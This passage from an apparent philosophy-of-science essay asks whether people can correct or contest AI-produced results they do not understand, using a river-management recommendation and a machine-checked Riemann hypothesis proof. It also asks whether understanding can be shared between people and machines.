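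An early version of the worry about relying on answers we don't understand involves an oracle that predicts a spaceship will explode but offers no remedy. The worry also applies to a machine that does offer remedies. Suppose an AI that has been right for ten years recommends a way of managing a river, and a farmer downstream says the plan will ruin her land in a dry spring. If engineers know that the plan works by holding back meltwater, they can ask whether her farm depends on that water and whether the model included it. If they know only that the AI has been right before, they have no good grounds for choosing whether to overrule the farmer or the AI.

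Readers could dispute Masullo's attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, and they found the step where it fails. They couldn't dispute Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis that way, but they didn't need to, because the kernels had already checked every line. Understanding matters most for correcting errors where no such independent check exists, as in most of medicine, ecology and economics.

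Evans and Duede's opponents can reply that people often correct things they do not understand. Regulators withdraw a drug when a trial shows that it harms patients, even if no one knows how it causes the harm. Audits, appeals and trials can all work on a system whose inner workings are unknown. But these methods mostly reveal a fault after it has done some damage, and they don't show what to change. Another machine might diagnose the fault, but people would then have to decide whether to believe that machine. Unless it could give them reasons they are able to weigh, the engineers would be in the same position as before.

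This argument requires less than Potochnik's. People who want to contest a decision need to understand the parts that bear on it and have someone on their side who can question the rest, but they do not need a beautiful theory. The argument also gives the public a practical reason to keep paying for human expertise after machines become better at research.

### Understanding shared between people and machines

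People and machines may be able to understand a subject together, though the discussion so far has assumed that only one or the other does. Communities already divide understanding between people who cannot fully follow one another, as geologists and geomorphologists do when they study river deltas. If a geologist can rely on a geomorphologist for half of an explanation, there is no obvious reason why a machine that answers questions just as well could not provide that half.

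The Riemann proof might already be an example. Lean's checkers guarantee the details, Naskręcki and others can explain how the estimate leads to the hypothesis, and Claude can help a reader with a particular passage. Together they can do things that none of the people could do alone. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method within ten days to related hypotheses for whole families of number systems, though its result still depended on three published theorems. De Regt and Dieks require that someone who understands an idea be able to use it in a new case.

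Strevens would ask who grasps the explanation. A student with a library card has access to all of physics, but nobody says the student and the library jointly understand it. The illusions Messeri and Crockett describe are a particular danger here, because people may mistake the machine's share of the understanding for their own.

A fair test would be to consider what each side can contribute without the other. In the delta case, either group could continue its own half of the work and teach it to students. If the machine went offline for a month, mathematicians could still explain how a zero in the wrong place would break the estimate, and they could apply that reasoning to other functions. They would have a certificate and a very long file for the part of the proof that produces the estimate from a chain of a thousand theta lifts, but they could not yet explain why the chain produces it.
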